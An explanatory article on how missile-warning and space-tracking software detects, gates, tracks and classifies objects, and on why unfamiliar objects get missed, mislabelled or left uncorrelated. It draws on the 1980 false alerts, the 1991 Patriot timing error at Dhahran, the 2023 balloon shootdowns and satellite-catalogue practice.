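# Automated missile warning and space tracking: what happens when the software cannot identify an object

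## What do missile-warning and space-tracking systems do, and where does software decide?

Missile-warning systems detect missile launches, estimate where the missiles are going and tell commanders. Space-tracking systems find and follow objects in orbit and keep a record of them. The two share equipment because a warhead coasting above the atmosphere and a dead rocket stage in low orbit look rather alike on radar. Both are small, solid objects moving at several kilometres a second.

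Missile warning and space tracking both produce far more data than people could read, so software sorts it first. People still make the most serious decisions, but only about objects that the software has already selected and labeled. This matters most when an object is of a kind that the software's developers did not anticipate.

### One launch, from satellite to command post

An infrared sensor can detect the hot exhaust of a rocket motor from 22,000 miles away. The American satellites of the Defense Support Program, which entered service in the early 1970s, did this from large spinning cylinders. Each had an off-axis telescope that swept across the face of the Earth with every rotation, and repeated sightings of the same exhaust gave a trajectory (Day, 2026, *A riddle, wrapped in a mystery, inside a payload container*). Their successors, the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System,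 can scan a wide territory and stare at one area at the same time, which helps them detect the weaker heat of short-range missiles, according to *Sensors and Command and Control*, a chapter from a study of missile defence by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Nearly all of the sensor's brightness readings are background. Software decides which readings are strong enough to count as detections of a real object. A single bright flash could be almost anything, so software also decides which later detections come from the same object and joins them into a track. It adds a new detection to the track only if the detection falls inside a gate, the region around the object's predicted position. Classification then assigns the track a type, such as ballistic missile, aircraft or rocket body.

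After a run of false alerts in 1980, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that the system classified launches by comparing the infrared signature of a burning motor with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. This method is sensible, but it works best on types of missile that have already been observed in flight.

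In newer designs, more of this work happens in orbit. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes the steps for a planned system of low-orbit satellites. A processor on board each satellite finds possible missiles in the raw images and forms two-dimensional tracks, which record each object's position, motion across the field of view and brightness. The satellite sends these tracks to the ground as standard messages. Software there combines tracks from several satellites into a three-dimensional track, because a single satellite can measure an object's direction but not its distance. Military and intelligence leaders receive the results in near real time and decide what to do. If the on-board processor discards a faint reading, a person may never see it.

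Some minutes after launch, the missile rises above the horizon of a ground radar, and software repeats the same decisions on the radar echoes. Once its motor has burnt out, a ballistic missile coasts under gravity, so software can work out roughly where it will land from a short stretch of track. Identifying the object exactly takes more information. CSIS explains that the big early-warning radars use low frequencies, which cover huge areas but give them little ability to distinguish a warhead from the debris around it. Radars at higher frequencies produce much sharper images, but only of a narrow patch of sky, and they depend on other sensors to direct them to the right place.

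The results go to the command posts, where people take over. In 1980 there were four posts, and the main one belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Data from the satellites and from Pave Paws, a radar built to detect missiles launched from submarines, went straight to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. When the data were threatening or ambiguous, the duty officers at the four posts conferred under a fixed procedure, and NORAD's commander judged whether North America was under threat. Hart and Goldwater stressed that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only they could order any action.

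### One object in orbit, from radar to catalogue

CSIS notes that the early-warning radars also watch space. When a piece of metal crosses a radar's field of view, software turns the echoes into detections and the detections into a track, much as it would for a missile. But it then uses the Space Force's catalogue of known orbiting objects and their current orbits to predict which objects should be passing through that part of the sky at that moment. If the track fits one of the predictions closely enough, the software credits it to that object and uses the new measurements to refine the recorded orbit. No person needs to be involved on an ordinary pass.

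A track that matches nothing in the catalogue is called an uncorrelated track. It might come from a new satellite, a fragment of an old one, or a known satellite that has fired its thrusters since its orbit was last measured. An analyst has to decide whether to ask other sensors to observe the object and, eventually, whether to add it to the catalogue. The new entry may contain little more than an orbit and a rough size. People need other evidence to characterise the object, which means establishing what it is, what it can do and whether it is a threat. They usually have hours or days to collect that evidence, whereas a missile-warning crew has minutes.

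### Setting the threshold

Both chains start with the software deciding whether a reading is strong enough to be a real object, using a threshold that people set. A lower threshold misses fewer real threats but causes more false alarms, which are warnings with no threat behind them. Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem because other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a missile in infrared.

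An invented example shows the size of the effect. In it, a sensor observes 10,000 harmless heat sources and 100 missile launches, and software scores each for brightness. The harmless sources average 10 and the launches average 18. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of the scores lie within 2 points of their average. The software raises an alert for every score above the threshold.

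| Threshold | False alarms, from 10,000 harmless sources | Misses, from 100 launches |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | about 228 | about 2 |
| 16 | about 13 | about 16 |
| 18 | fewer than 1 | 50 |

Lowering the threshold from 16 to 14 catches 14 more launches but adds over 200 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For nuclear attack, the United States accepted a lot of checking in order to have a sensitive system. In 1979, by Hart and Goldwater's count, the command posts held 78 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones about other sensor detections and changes to the sensors.

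In the same example, a new kind of missile might have a cooler exhaust that averages 13 instead of 18. With the threshold at 14, the software would miss about 69 of every 100 launches of the new missile, compared with 2 of every 100 launches of the familiar kind. There would still be 228 false alarms, so neither the false alarms nor the system's record against familiar missiles would show the problem.

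### Dual phenomenology

Changing a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better information. For decades, the United States has sought it through dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with two sensors that rely on different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a burning motor, while radars detect radio waves reflected by a solid object. Hart and Goldwater described the pairing as a fundamental feature of the warning system and an important cross-check on ambiguous data.

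Requiring both kinds of sensor to agree works because they tend to make different mistakes. The Defense Support Program's satellites could detect forest fires and volcanic eruptions (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*), but a fire gives a radar no solid object to track. An old rocket body gives a good radar echo but has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. In the invented example, if the threshold stays at 14 and a radar confirms 1 in 100 of the satellite's false alarms and 95 in 100 of the launches the satellite catches, requiring agreement leaves about 2 false alarms and 7 misses. Both numbers are lower than for the satellite alone at a threshold of 16. The gain would shrink if the same event could fool both sensors.

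The second sensor also takes time to report. An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes, and the radars of 1980 would have detected it several minutes after the satellites. A missile from a submarine offshore could arrive much sooner, perhaps before anyone had finished comparing the two sources. The cross-check also covers only the sensors, so it cannot catch errors introduced later. In June 1980, a faulty circuit in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts added missiles to those messages that no satellite or radar had detected.

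Agreement between two sensors is also better evidence that an object exists than of what it is. If a heat sensor and a radar both detect an object that resembles nothing on file, the crew can be fairly sure it is there but still be unable to identify it.

### What "cannot identify" can mean

When people say that a system could not identify an object, they may mean one of three different events, each with different remedies.

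The software may never have tracked the object. Perhaps the object was too faint for the detection threshold, was outside every sensor's view, or moved so oddly that the software never linked its detections together. Nothing appears on a screen, so the supervisor, the person on duty who must judge the software's output and decide what happens next, has no reason to look for it. Budget decisions can also cause objects to be missed. CSIS recounts that in 2013 the US Air Force proposed running Cobra Dane, a large radar in the Aleutian Islands, at a quarter of its power to save $5 million, which would have reduced its ability to track objects in space. After North Korean provocations, the Air Force kept the radar at full power. Had it gone ahead with the reduction, the radar would presumably have stopped detecting some small objects, and the software would not have issued an alert.

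In other cases the software tracks a real object but gives it the wrong label. Hart and Goldwater record that on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo that watched for submarine-launched missiles picked up a rocket body close to falling out of orbit, which led to a false report of a launch and an impact. The opposite mistake, labeling a missile as debris, is worse and much harder to notice.

The third outcome is an unknown report, in which the software finds that an object is real but reports that it cannot characterise it. Only this outcome alerts the supervisor to a problem.

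Designers can turn one outcome into another, often without meaning to. If they require the software to assign a known type to every track, it stops reporting unknowns and mislabels some of those objects instead. If they raise the detection threshold so that the crew sees fewer puzzling objects, some of those objects go untracked. A low count of unknown reports is therefore weak evidence that a system classifies well, because a system that mislabels or loses unfamiliar objects can produce the same count.

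### The sensors in service in late 2026

The Space Force retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026, more than fifty years after the first one launched, Albon reported. The Space-Based Infrared System now provides missile warning, with six satellites in geostationary orbit and four sensors in highly elliptical orbits, according to Fakti.bg's *Satellites that monitored the threat of World War III*. Accounts differ on when its high-orbit successor will be launched. Fakti.bg expected the first launches within months, while 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美太空軍退役逾半世紀預警衛星 新世代部署延宕恐現戰力空窗*, gave dates that could slip as far as 2029.

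These satellites are suited to tracking missiles with a powerful booster and a predictable path. Hypersonic weapons fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, and many can manoeuvre. After the booster burns out, an infrared sensor can detect only the glow of the weapon's air-heated body, which is far dimmer than rocket exhaust. If the weapon manoeuvres, its later path can't be predicted from its early path. GAO writes that current satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track hypersonic weapons.

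The low-orbit system is meant to address this. Its satellites will fly much closer to the target, which should make a dim object easier to follow. But each can watch a given area for only about ten minutes, so the Space Development Agency, the Pentagon body in charge, plans at least 300 to 500 satellites, including those that relay data. The satellites' speed over the ground also makes it harder for software to separate a target from the clutter behind it, so the threshold problem arises here too.

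Most of this system is not yet in place. An agency official told GAO that a small demonstration batch has tracked a short-range ballistic missile into the last phase of its flight. Of the 154 satellites in the first operational batch, 84 were in orbit by 10 October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) reported that the first 63 were data relays, and the next 21 were too. If those counts are right, none of the batch's 28 tracking satellites had been launched by then. The agency expects the batch to provide its first capability in 2027.

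## How does software follow a moving object, and why does an unfamiliar one get lost?

Hypersonic weapons are dim, and they also do not fly where tracking software predicts. Wrong predictions are a problem for every kind of sensor. The software accepts new detections only near an object's predicted position, so it can lose anything that moves in a way the developers did not allow for.

### The tracking loop

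A sensor scans the sky at intervals. Each scan produces a batch of detections, with nothing to show which object each one belongs to. *Target Tracking*, Orguner's lecture slides for engineering students, gives the usual rule that each detection either updates an existing track or starts a tentative one. Software confirms a tentative track only if more detections follow in a consistent pattern. One version of this test, which random noise rarely passes, requires a detection in each of the first two scans and then in at least two of the next three.

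Joining the first two detections is hard because the software does not yet have a velocity to predict from. Orguner describes one method that accepts a second detection only if the fastest expected object could have covered the distance in the time between looks. If the developers set that maximum speed at 2,000 metres a second and the radar looks every 10 seconds, the software searches within 20 km of the first detection. An object flying at 3,000 metres a second would be 30 km away by the second look, so the software would not connect its detections or start a track.

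Once a track exists, the software repeats a short loop that starts with predicting the object's next position. The prediction uses a motion model, a set of equations for how the object moves. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends starting with the simplest model, constant velocity, and adding turns or acceleration only if the tracker's errors suggest that they would help. A ballistic model, in which gravity is the only force, is the natural choice for a warhead coasting above the atmosphere. The software also calculates how far off the prediction is likely to be.

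When the next batch of detections arrives, the software compares each one with the prediction. It squares the miss distance, divides by the variance it expected (the square of the expected error), and checks the result against a threshold. For one coordinate the gate test is:

d² = (z − ẑ)² / S, and the detection passes if d² ≤ γ

Here z is the measured position, ẑ is the predicted position, γ is the threshold, and S is the expected variance, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the sensor. If the motion model and the expected errors are right, a threshold of 6.6 accepts 99% of the object's real detections when one coordinate is measured. With two coordinates, the 99% threshold is 9.2.

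If several detections pass, the simplest trackers take the nearest. The software then moves its position estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the detection, and further if the sensor is precise. For example, if the prediction has an expected error of 160 m and the sensor has one of 120 m, the combined expected error is 200 m, because the variances add. A detection 300 m from the prediction scores 2.25, which passes easily, and the software moves its estimate 192 m towards the detection. It also corrects the velocity, and the loop starts again.

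When no detection falls inside the gate, the software lets the track coast, which means it keeps predicting without new data. The expected error grows with each miss, so the gate widens and the software has some chance of finding the object again. After a set number of misses in a row, it deletes the track.

### A turn that breaks a track

Suppose the object starts turning at 30 m/s², about three times the acceleration of gravity, while the software still uses a ballistic model. The object's distance from the predicted position is half the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time since the turn began. In the table, the expected error stays at 200 m and the sensor does not observe the object during that time.

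| Seconds since the last accepted detection | Distance from the prediction | Score | Passes at 6.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 m | 0.1 | yes |
| 4 | 240 m | 1.4 | yes |
| 6 | 540 m | 7.3 | no |
| 8 | 960 m | 23 | no |
| 10 | 1,500 m | 56 | no |

The gate extends 515 m on either side of the prediction, and the object leaves it just before six seconds. At 10 seconds the object may still be giving a good radar echo, but the detection scores 56, above the threshold of 6.6, so the software rejects it and the track breaks.

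Frequent looks make an object much easier to follow. The prediction error grows with the square of the time between looks, so halving that time cuts the error to a quarter, and each accepted detection lets the software correct its velocity estimate before the next prediction. The software can therefore follow an object through slow turns and short gaps even with the wrong model of its motion. It is more likely to lose an object that turns hard during a gap in coverage, such as during a handover between sensors.

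An object can stay on the screen after its track breaks. The rejected detections can start a new tentative track, which the software will confirm if the object settles into a path that the model can follow. Meanwhile, the old track coasts along the ballistic path. For a while the crew may see two objects, or one that disappears and another that appears nearby, and someone has to work out that they are the same. If the object keeps turning hard, every new track may break before the software can confirm it.

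The rules for deleting tracks have weaknesses too. Orguner points out that counting hits does not distinguish a smooth track from a ragged one, provided their detections fall inside the gate. Some trackers instead use a running score, which rises when detections fit the prediction and falls when they do not. But an object that the software has followed for a long time builds up such a high score that a recent run of bad fits makes little difference. Designers address this by giving old evidence less weight or by watching for a sharp fall from the track's best score.

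### What a wider gate costs

An obvious remedy is to widen the gate. Accepting the 1,500 m miss would require a threshold of about 56 instead of 6.6, which makes the gate 2.9 times as wide in one coordinate. Widening it by the same factor in two dimensions makes its area 8.5 times as large, which agrees with the formula in *Controlled Tracking in Urban Terrain* (2018), where the area of a two-dimensional gate grows in proportion to the threshold. In three dimensions, the volume becomes about 25 times as large.

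The wider gate also takes in noise, debris and other objects. If the original three-dimensional gate caught a stray detection in one look out of 20, the wider one would catch an average of 1.2 per look. A tracker that takes the nearest detection would then often update the track with the wrong one. Its next prediction would start from a false position and velocity, so the real object might fall outside even the wider gate. The track could continue on stray detections, which is arguably worse than losing it, because the crew would have no obvious sign of the error.

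Some trackers do not settle on a single detection so early. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes software that averages over all the detections in the gate, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one. Another method keeps several possible histories of the object and drops the unlikely ones as more data arrive. Both work better in crowded scenes but need more computing. Keeping several histories also delays the answer, which a missile-warning crew needs within minutes.

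One common way to check a tracker's records for a badly set gate is to average the scores of accepted detections. For one coordinate, the average should be 1. Or (2025) proved in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* that this check is biased, because the largest misses never enter the average. A 99% gate in one coordinate lowers the average to about 0.92 by Or's formula, even when every assumption is correct. The error is small, but some trackers use these scores to adjust themselves. Such a tracker sets its expected error too low, which narrows the gate, and it then rejects more valid detections. Or's proof assumes a correct motion model. The bias is probably larger for an unfamiliar object, because the gate excludes the detections that would show the model is wrong.

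### Several motion models at once

A better remedy is to run several motion models in parallel, such as one for a ballistic path, one for a gentle turn and one for a hard turn. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Guidance Law with Target Input Estimation* (2026) describes the standard method, the interacting multiple model filter. With each new measurement, the software gives every model a starting estimate that blends in the other models' results. Each model then makes a prediction and corrects it using the measurement. The software gives more weight to the models that predicted well and combines all the results into one estimate.

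The blending addresses a problem with an older method that lacked it. During a long steady flight, that method could put nearly all the weight on one model, and the tracker then had trouble recovering when the object manoeuvred, according to Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase*.

In the worked example, a second model that assumes a 30 m/s² turn would predict the object's position almost exactly. That model covers a turn in only one direction, so the software needs a third model for the other. An object turning at 15 m/s² would still end up 750 m from each of the two nearest predictions and score 14 against each. The designers can cover the turns in between by adding more models or by giving each model a larger expected error, but a larger expected error widens the gates again.

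Adding models eventually stops helping. Gaudet and colleagues explain that no finite set can cover every manoeuvre, that each extra model takes computing time, and that spreading the weight over many models can make the combined estimate less accurate. They also simulated an interceptor chasing a target that flew at 3,000 to 4,000 metres a second and could accelerate at up to 4 g. They counted how often the interceptor passed within 25 cm of the target using a single-model tracker, a seven-model tracker, and a single-model tracker with a neural network that estimated how the target's acceleration was changing. They tuned all three on smooth manoeuvres, called weaves, and abrupt ones, called jinks. Each figure below comes from 5,000 simulated engagements.

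| Target's behaviour | Single model | Seven models | Single model with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaves and jinks (used for tuning) | 40% | 47% | 62% |
| No evasive manoeuvre | 81% | 71% | 86% |
| Step: a sudden sustained acceleration | 83% | 72% | 72% |
| Weave with abrupt reversals | 26% | 31% | 46% |
| Weave with varying frequency | 23% | 31% | 58% |

The seven-model tracker did better than the single-model one on the manoeuvres used for tuning and on two unfamiliar ones that resemble them. It did worse against a target that took no evasive action and against the step, an unfamiliar manoeuvre of a different kind. The neural network's lead also disappeared on the step. Gaudet and colleagues think tuning on steps would probably have helped the seven-model tracker, but might have made it worse on the harder manoeuvres.

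The results concern hitting a target, which requires far more accuracy than keeping a track. The test also does not isolate the effect of adding models, because the single-model and seven-model trackers used different assumptions about random error. Still, the results suggest that software tuned for difficult targets can perform worse on easy ones, and that success with one unfamiliar manoeuvre does not reliably predict success with another.

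### Why gliders break ballistic predictions

Until recently, it was easier to predict where missiles were headed, according to GAO's *Can DOD’s Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026). The tracking loop follows a ballistic warhead very well because the warhead coasts under gravity for most of its flight.

A hypersonic glide vehicle starts out in much the same way. *Flight Envelope Protection for a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Using Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a typical flight, in which a booster rocket carries the vehicle to about 100 km and the two separate. The vehicle steers with small thrusters until it is back in denser air, then uses aerodynamic forces to steer, as an aircraft does, while it glides towards its target.

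Lift alone makes a ballistic prediction wrong, even if the glider never turns. At 3,000 metres a second, a glider needs roughly 8 m/s² of lift to hold its height. A ballistic model leaves this out, so its prediction is 400 m too low after 10 seconds and 1,600 m too low after 20. With an expected error of 200 m, the glider passes the gate test at 10 seconds with a score of 4 and fails it at 20 seconds with a score of 64.

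Steady lift is fairly easy to handle because developers can add it to the motion model and let the software estimate its strength. Turns are harder because a glider can bank at any time, tilting its lift sideways. No model can predict a turn that has not started, so the software has to allow for a wide range of future positions or get frequent observations. The need for frequent observations is presumably a large part of the reason for the large low-orbit constellation.

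Researchers are also training software to predict the paths of gliders. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) reviews several attempts, including one that accurately forecast the paths of three types of glider. According to the review, a single model may not adapt well to varied flights. A glider with a different shape or different tactics could still follow a path unlike those in the training data.

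### The Patriot failure at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot missile battery protecting the nearby air base never engaged the Scud. The fullest account is GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

The Army had designed Patriot to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 mph. A battery was supposed to move often to avoid detection and run for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. The Army had never used Patriot against them before.

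Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the software used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to calculate a range gate, the area where the object should appear next. The system then processed only what was inside that area. Finding the object there also confirmed that it was a Scud, so an object outside the range gate was neither tracked nor confirmed as a Scud.

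The prediction went wrong because of an error in how Patriot calculated time. Its clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the computer then converted for its calculations. The computer, a 1970s design, held only 24 bits per number, so the conversion lost a little precision. The error grew in proportion to how long the system had been running.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
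|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. The Dhahran battery had been running for over 100. By GAO's figures the shift was then five times the distance at which tracking failed. (The 687 m implies a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. At the Mach 5 that GAO gives for a Scud, it would be nearer 575 m, which makes no difference to the outcome.)

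The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses. The slow clock would have mattered less if both times had contained the same error, because subtracting one from the other would have removed it. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains that the program included a more accurate way of converting the time, but the programmers had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the error remained.

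On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. Army officials could have extrapolated the 20-hour limit from this, but they did not, because they assumed that other users were not running their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

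The Israelis noticed the shift because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down unexpectedly.

A correct range gate might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. But the tracking failure is well established, because GAO checked the Army's explanation against the program itself. Scuds were no longer a new kind of target by then, and the Army had already modified Patriot's software several times during the conflict to deal with them. The battery lost track of this one because it had been running far longer than the designers expected.

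### The balloons of 2023

Software can also discard an object before starting a track. On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. The balloon was up to 200 feet tall and carried a payload about the size of a regional jet. At a briefing two days later, General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD, said that his command had failed to detect earlier balloons that approached or crossed North America. Intelligence agencies learned of them afterwards by other means. VanHerck called this a "domain awareness gap" (transcript in Erickson, 2023, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*).

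At a briefing on 12 February, VanHerck said that radars filter what they detect by speed, using settings he called velocity gates (Erickson, 2023, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*). Unlike the gate in the tracking loop, these apply to an object's speed and do not depend on a prediction. They remove slow clutter that would otherwise fill the screen. Operators can also filter by altitude. A balloon drifts with the wind, so a filter against slow clutter can easily remove it.

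After the Chinese balloon, NORAD adjusted some of these filters. Its deputy commander told Canada's parliament that NORAD had been using its radars mainly to look for long-range aircraft and cruise missiles, and that it had changed the filter to pick up slower objects with weaker radar echoes. The change risked more false contacts, perhaps from birds or windblown dust, according to the record on openparliament.ca, which publishes Canadian parliamentary proceedings.

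More objects turned up almost at once, and within three days fighters had shot down one off northern Alaska, one over Yukon and one over Lake Huron. The deputy commander thought the new filter settings had probably made these detections possible. Melissa Dalton, a senior Pentagon official, said more cautiously that the radar changes "may at least partly explain" the increase. VanHerck said crews were also on heightened alert. Because both changes happened in the same week, nobody can say how much each contributed.

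The old filters likely explain why NORAD missed some of the earlier balloons, but public statements do not confirm this. VanHerck did not say so directly, and even before adjusting the filters, NORAD knew about the large Chinese balloon as it approached Alaska.

A reporter asked why NORAD had not changed the filters sooner, given that the administration had briefed Congress about Chinese balloons the previous August. VanHerck answered that NORAD had seen no need until it learned from the February balloon how slow such objects were. Dalton added that analysts had understood much of the earlier intelligence only in retrospect.

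The Lake Huron object shows how hard it was to keep tracking these targets, even with the new settings. On the afternoon of 11 February, NORAD detected a radar contact about 70 miles north of the US border. VanHerck sent F-15s, which arrived over Montana shortly before dark without the data link that normally lets ground radars direct the fighters' sensors. The pilots could not find the object, and then the radar operators lost the track. Several hours later, an intermittent contact appeared further east and moved towards Wisconsin. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but had not confirmed it. The software had lost one track and started another, and people had to guess whether both came from the same object.

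Fighters shot it down the next day, but VanHerck still could not say what any of the three objects was. They were very small, and the pilots flew past them too fast for him to trust a description. He would not even call them balloons, because he did not know how they stayed in the air. NORAD had solved part of its detection problem but could not characterise the objects it found. VanHerck said that over the years fighters had also taken off to investigate radar tracks that turned out to be birds or weather, or that nobody ever explained.

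One of the three may have been a hobby balloon launched by the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade, Task & Purpose reported.

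## How does a satellite catalogue handle an object it has no record of?

Crews who track satellites can compare an unfamiliar object with the Space Force's catalogue, whereas NORAD's crews had no list of objects drifting over North America to compare with the Lake Huron contact. The catalogue records the paths of objects in orbit, most of which software can predict days ahead, so an unfamiliar object soon shows up as a track that fits none of them. Identifying it can take anything from a day to several decades.

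### Matching a track to a known orbit

The 18th Space Defense Squadron in California maintains the American catalogue, according to NASA. Since September 2025 it has used software called ATLAS, which matches observations to orbits and detects manoeuvres, among other tasks, according to Ayre's *ATLAS*. To match a new track, the software first rules out known objects whose predicted positions were too far away, much as the tracking loop does with its gate. It scores the rest by how far each prediction missed and picks the best fit. Where satellites fly close together, it has to match several tracks and objects at once to avoid assigning two tracks to the same satellite.

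*Space Surveillance with High-Frequency Radar* (2025) describes how software handles a track that fits no catalogue entry. The software first compares the track with earlier unmatched ones. If none of them match, it estimates an orbit from the new track alone and looks for the object on later passes. An "uncorrelated" track is therefore one that the software failed to match, and it may come from a satellite that the crew has followed for years.

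A satellite 500 km up moves at 7.6 km a second, so one that arrives five seconds late is 38 km from its predicted position. Air drag and small boosts cause such errors because they change an object's arrival time much more than its path. Some software allows for this. *Space Surveillance with High-Frequency Radar* describes a Starlink satellite that had strayed from its catalogued orbit. The software shifted that orbit until it fitted the track, which was enough to identify the satellite but gave a poor estimate of its true orbit. Drag is strongest just before re-entry, so objects like the falling rocket body behind the false launch report of October 1979 are especially hard to predict.

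### How one satellite becomes two

Suppose a satellite is in a circular orbit 500 km up, going round once every 95 minutes. Its operator fires a thruster and adds 1 metre a second to its speed. The satellite climbs by an average of 1.8 km, and in the higher orbit each lap takes 2.2 seconds longer. So although the burn pushed it forwards, it falls further behind its predicted position on every lap:

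distance behind ≈ 3 × change in speed × time since the burn

In this example, the software accepts a match only if the track is within 20 km of the prediction.

| Time since the burn | Distance behind the prediction | Late by | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 orbit | 17 km | 2 s | yes |
| 2 orbits | 34 km | 4 s | no |
| 12 hours | 130 km | 17 s | no |
| 1 day | 259 km | 34 s | no |
| 3 days | 778 km | 102 s | no |

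If a radar observes a satellite within one orbit of an engine burn, the software accepts the track and corrects the orbit. If the first observation comes a day after the burn, the radar finds nothing at the predicted time. Half a minute later, an object crosses the beam on nearly the same path and matches no catalogue entry. The software now has a missing satellite and an object it has no record of. If nobody recognises that they are the same satellite, the squadron may eventually list the first as lost and give the second a new number.

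An analyst comparing the two orbits would probably guess that they belong to the same satellite. Software can check this by calculating what burn would have turned the old orbit into the new one, and when. If the change needed a burn of only 1 metre a second, which an ordinary satellite can easily make, the two are probably the same object. The check is less reliable if the satellite thrusts gently for days or if nearby satellites could also have made the move. Researchers are still working on better methods. *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection* (Han, Choi and Kong, 2026) uses the interacting multiple model filter, which trackers also use for weaving missiles.

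### Other causes of an unmatched track

Orbital Radar's glossary entry *Uncorrelated track* lists manoeuvres, break-ups, new launches and small debris as causes. Such a track can also come from a satellite releasing a smaller one, or from a sensor error. These causes leave different patterns, but one isolated track could come from any of them.

| Cause | What the software has | What can settle it |
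|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | A missing satellite and an unmatched track in a similar orbit | A plausible burn that links the two, or the operator's own data |
| New launch | A cluster of unmatched tracks soon after a launch | The launch time and site, and the operators' data |
| Break-up | Many unmatched tracks along one orbit | Orbits that lead back to one point at one time |
| Released object | An unmatched track beside a satellite that is still where it should be | Later passes in which the two draw apart |
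| Small debris | Faint, isolated tracks from a sensitive sensor | Repeated sightings |
| Sensor error | Many known objects that all miss their predictions, at one sensor only | A check against satellites with precisely known orbits |

The case in the last row is easy to misread if software examines each object separately. A sensor whose clock is one second slow puts every satellite in low orbit about 7.6 km from its predicted position, and the software might report this as many small manoeuvres.

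Newly launched satellites used to be easy to identify because a rocket usually carried only one or two. Some rockets now carry dozens for different owners. The European Space Agency's annual space environment report (ESA, 2026) charts how long trackers take to identify the satellites on these shared launches. It stops counting after 12 months and notes that trackers may never identify some of them. Until a satellite is identified, nobody knows which operator to call when it is about to pass too close to another.

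ESA has counted an average of 9.8 accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades, and break-ups in 2024 added more than 3,000 fragments to the catalogue.

An object may also go unmatched because its catalogue number is too long for the traditional format for sharing orbits, which has no room for a sixth digit. The catalogue ran out of five-digit numbers on 11 July 2026. CelesTrak warns in its *Satellite Catalog (SATCAT)*, a public copy of the American catalogue, that orbits for newly catalogued objects are not available in that format. A tracking station that still relied on the format would presumably be unable to match any of those objects.

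### From a rough orbit to a catalogue number

A low satellite crosses a radar's view in a few minutes, so a single pass covers only a small part of its orbit. An error of 1 metre a second in the estimated speed puts the next day's prediction 259 km out, as the burn did in the example. Analysts therefore try to have other sensors observe the object before the first orbit estimate becomes too inaccurate to find it.

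Reihs, Vananti and colleagues explain that several passes give a more reliable orbit than one. But a person or a program must first decide that the passes belong to the same object. American analysts have typically needed to link three or four unmatched tracks before they had an orbit worth keeping. Linking tracks can take months after a large break-up, when hundreds of fragments share similar orbits.

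A newly found piece of debris needs more than a good orbit to enter the main catalogue. *Analyst Objects*, a web page by the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell, gives the traditional requirements. The debris must stay up for more than one orbit, and trackers must follow it over many orbits and trace it to a particular launch. Until then it is an "analyst object" with a provisional number. Some of these numbers belong to a single object that trackers have followed for years. Others have been reused for objects in completely different orbits, and a few seem to come from estimates made before a launch, not from tracking.

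Tracing an object to its launch is sometimes easy. McDowell could assign some debris to a 1965 launch with fair confidence because its orbit was distinctive. It is harder when debris clouds overlap, as they did after three American Delta rocket stages exploded in 1973, 1975 and 1977. He can be pretty sure that certain pieces came from one of the three stages, but he cannot tell which. In the busiest orbits, so many launches could be responsible that he settles for names such as "Unknown SSO debris", where SSO stands for sun-synchronous orbit, a popular kind of near-polar orbit.

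### How many objects nobody can name

The counts of unidentified objects differ enormously.

| Count | Objects | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| CelesTrak, 15 November 2026 | 35,211 | 9 |
| ESA, end of 2025, all orbits | 44,964 | 11,087 |
| ESA, end of 2025, low orbit only | 25,060 | 45 |

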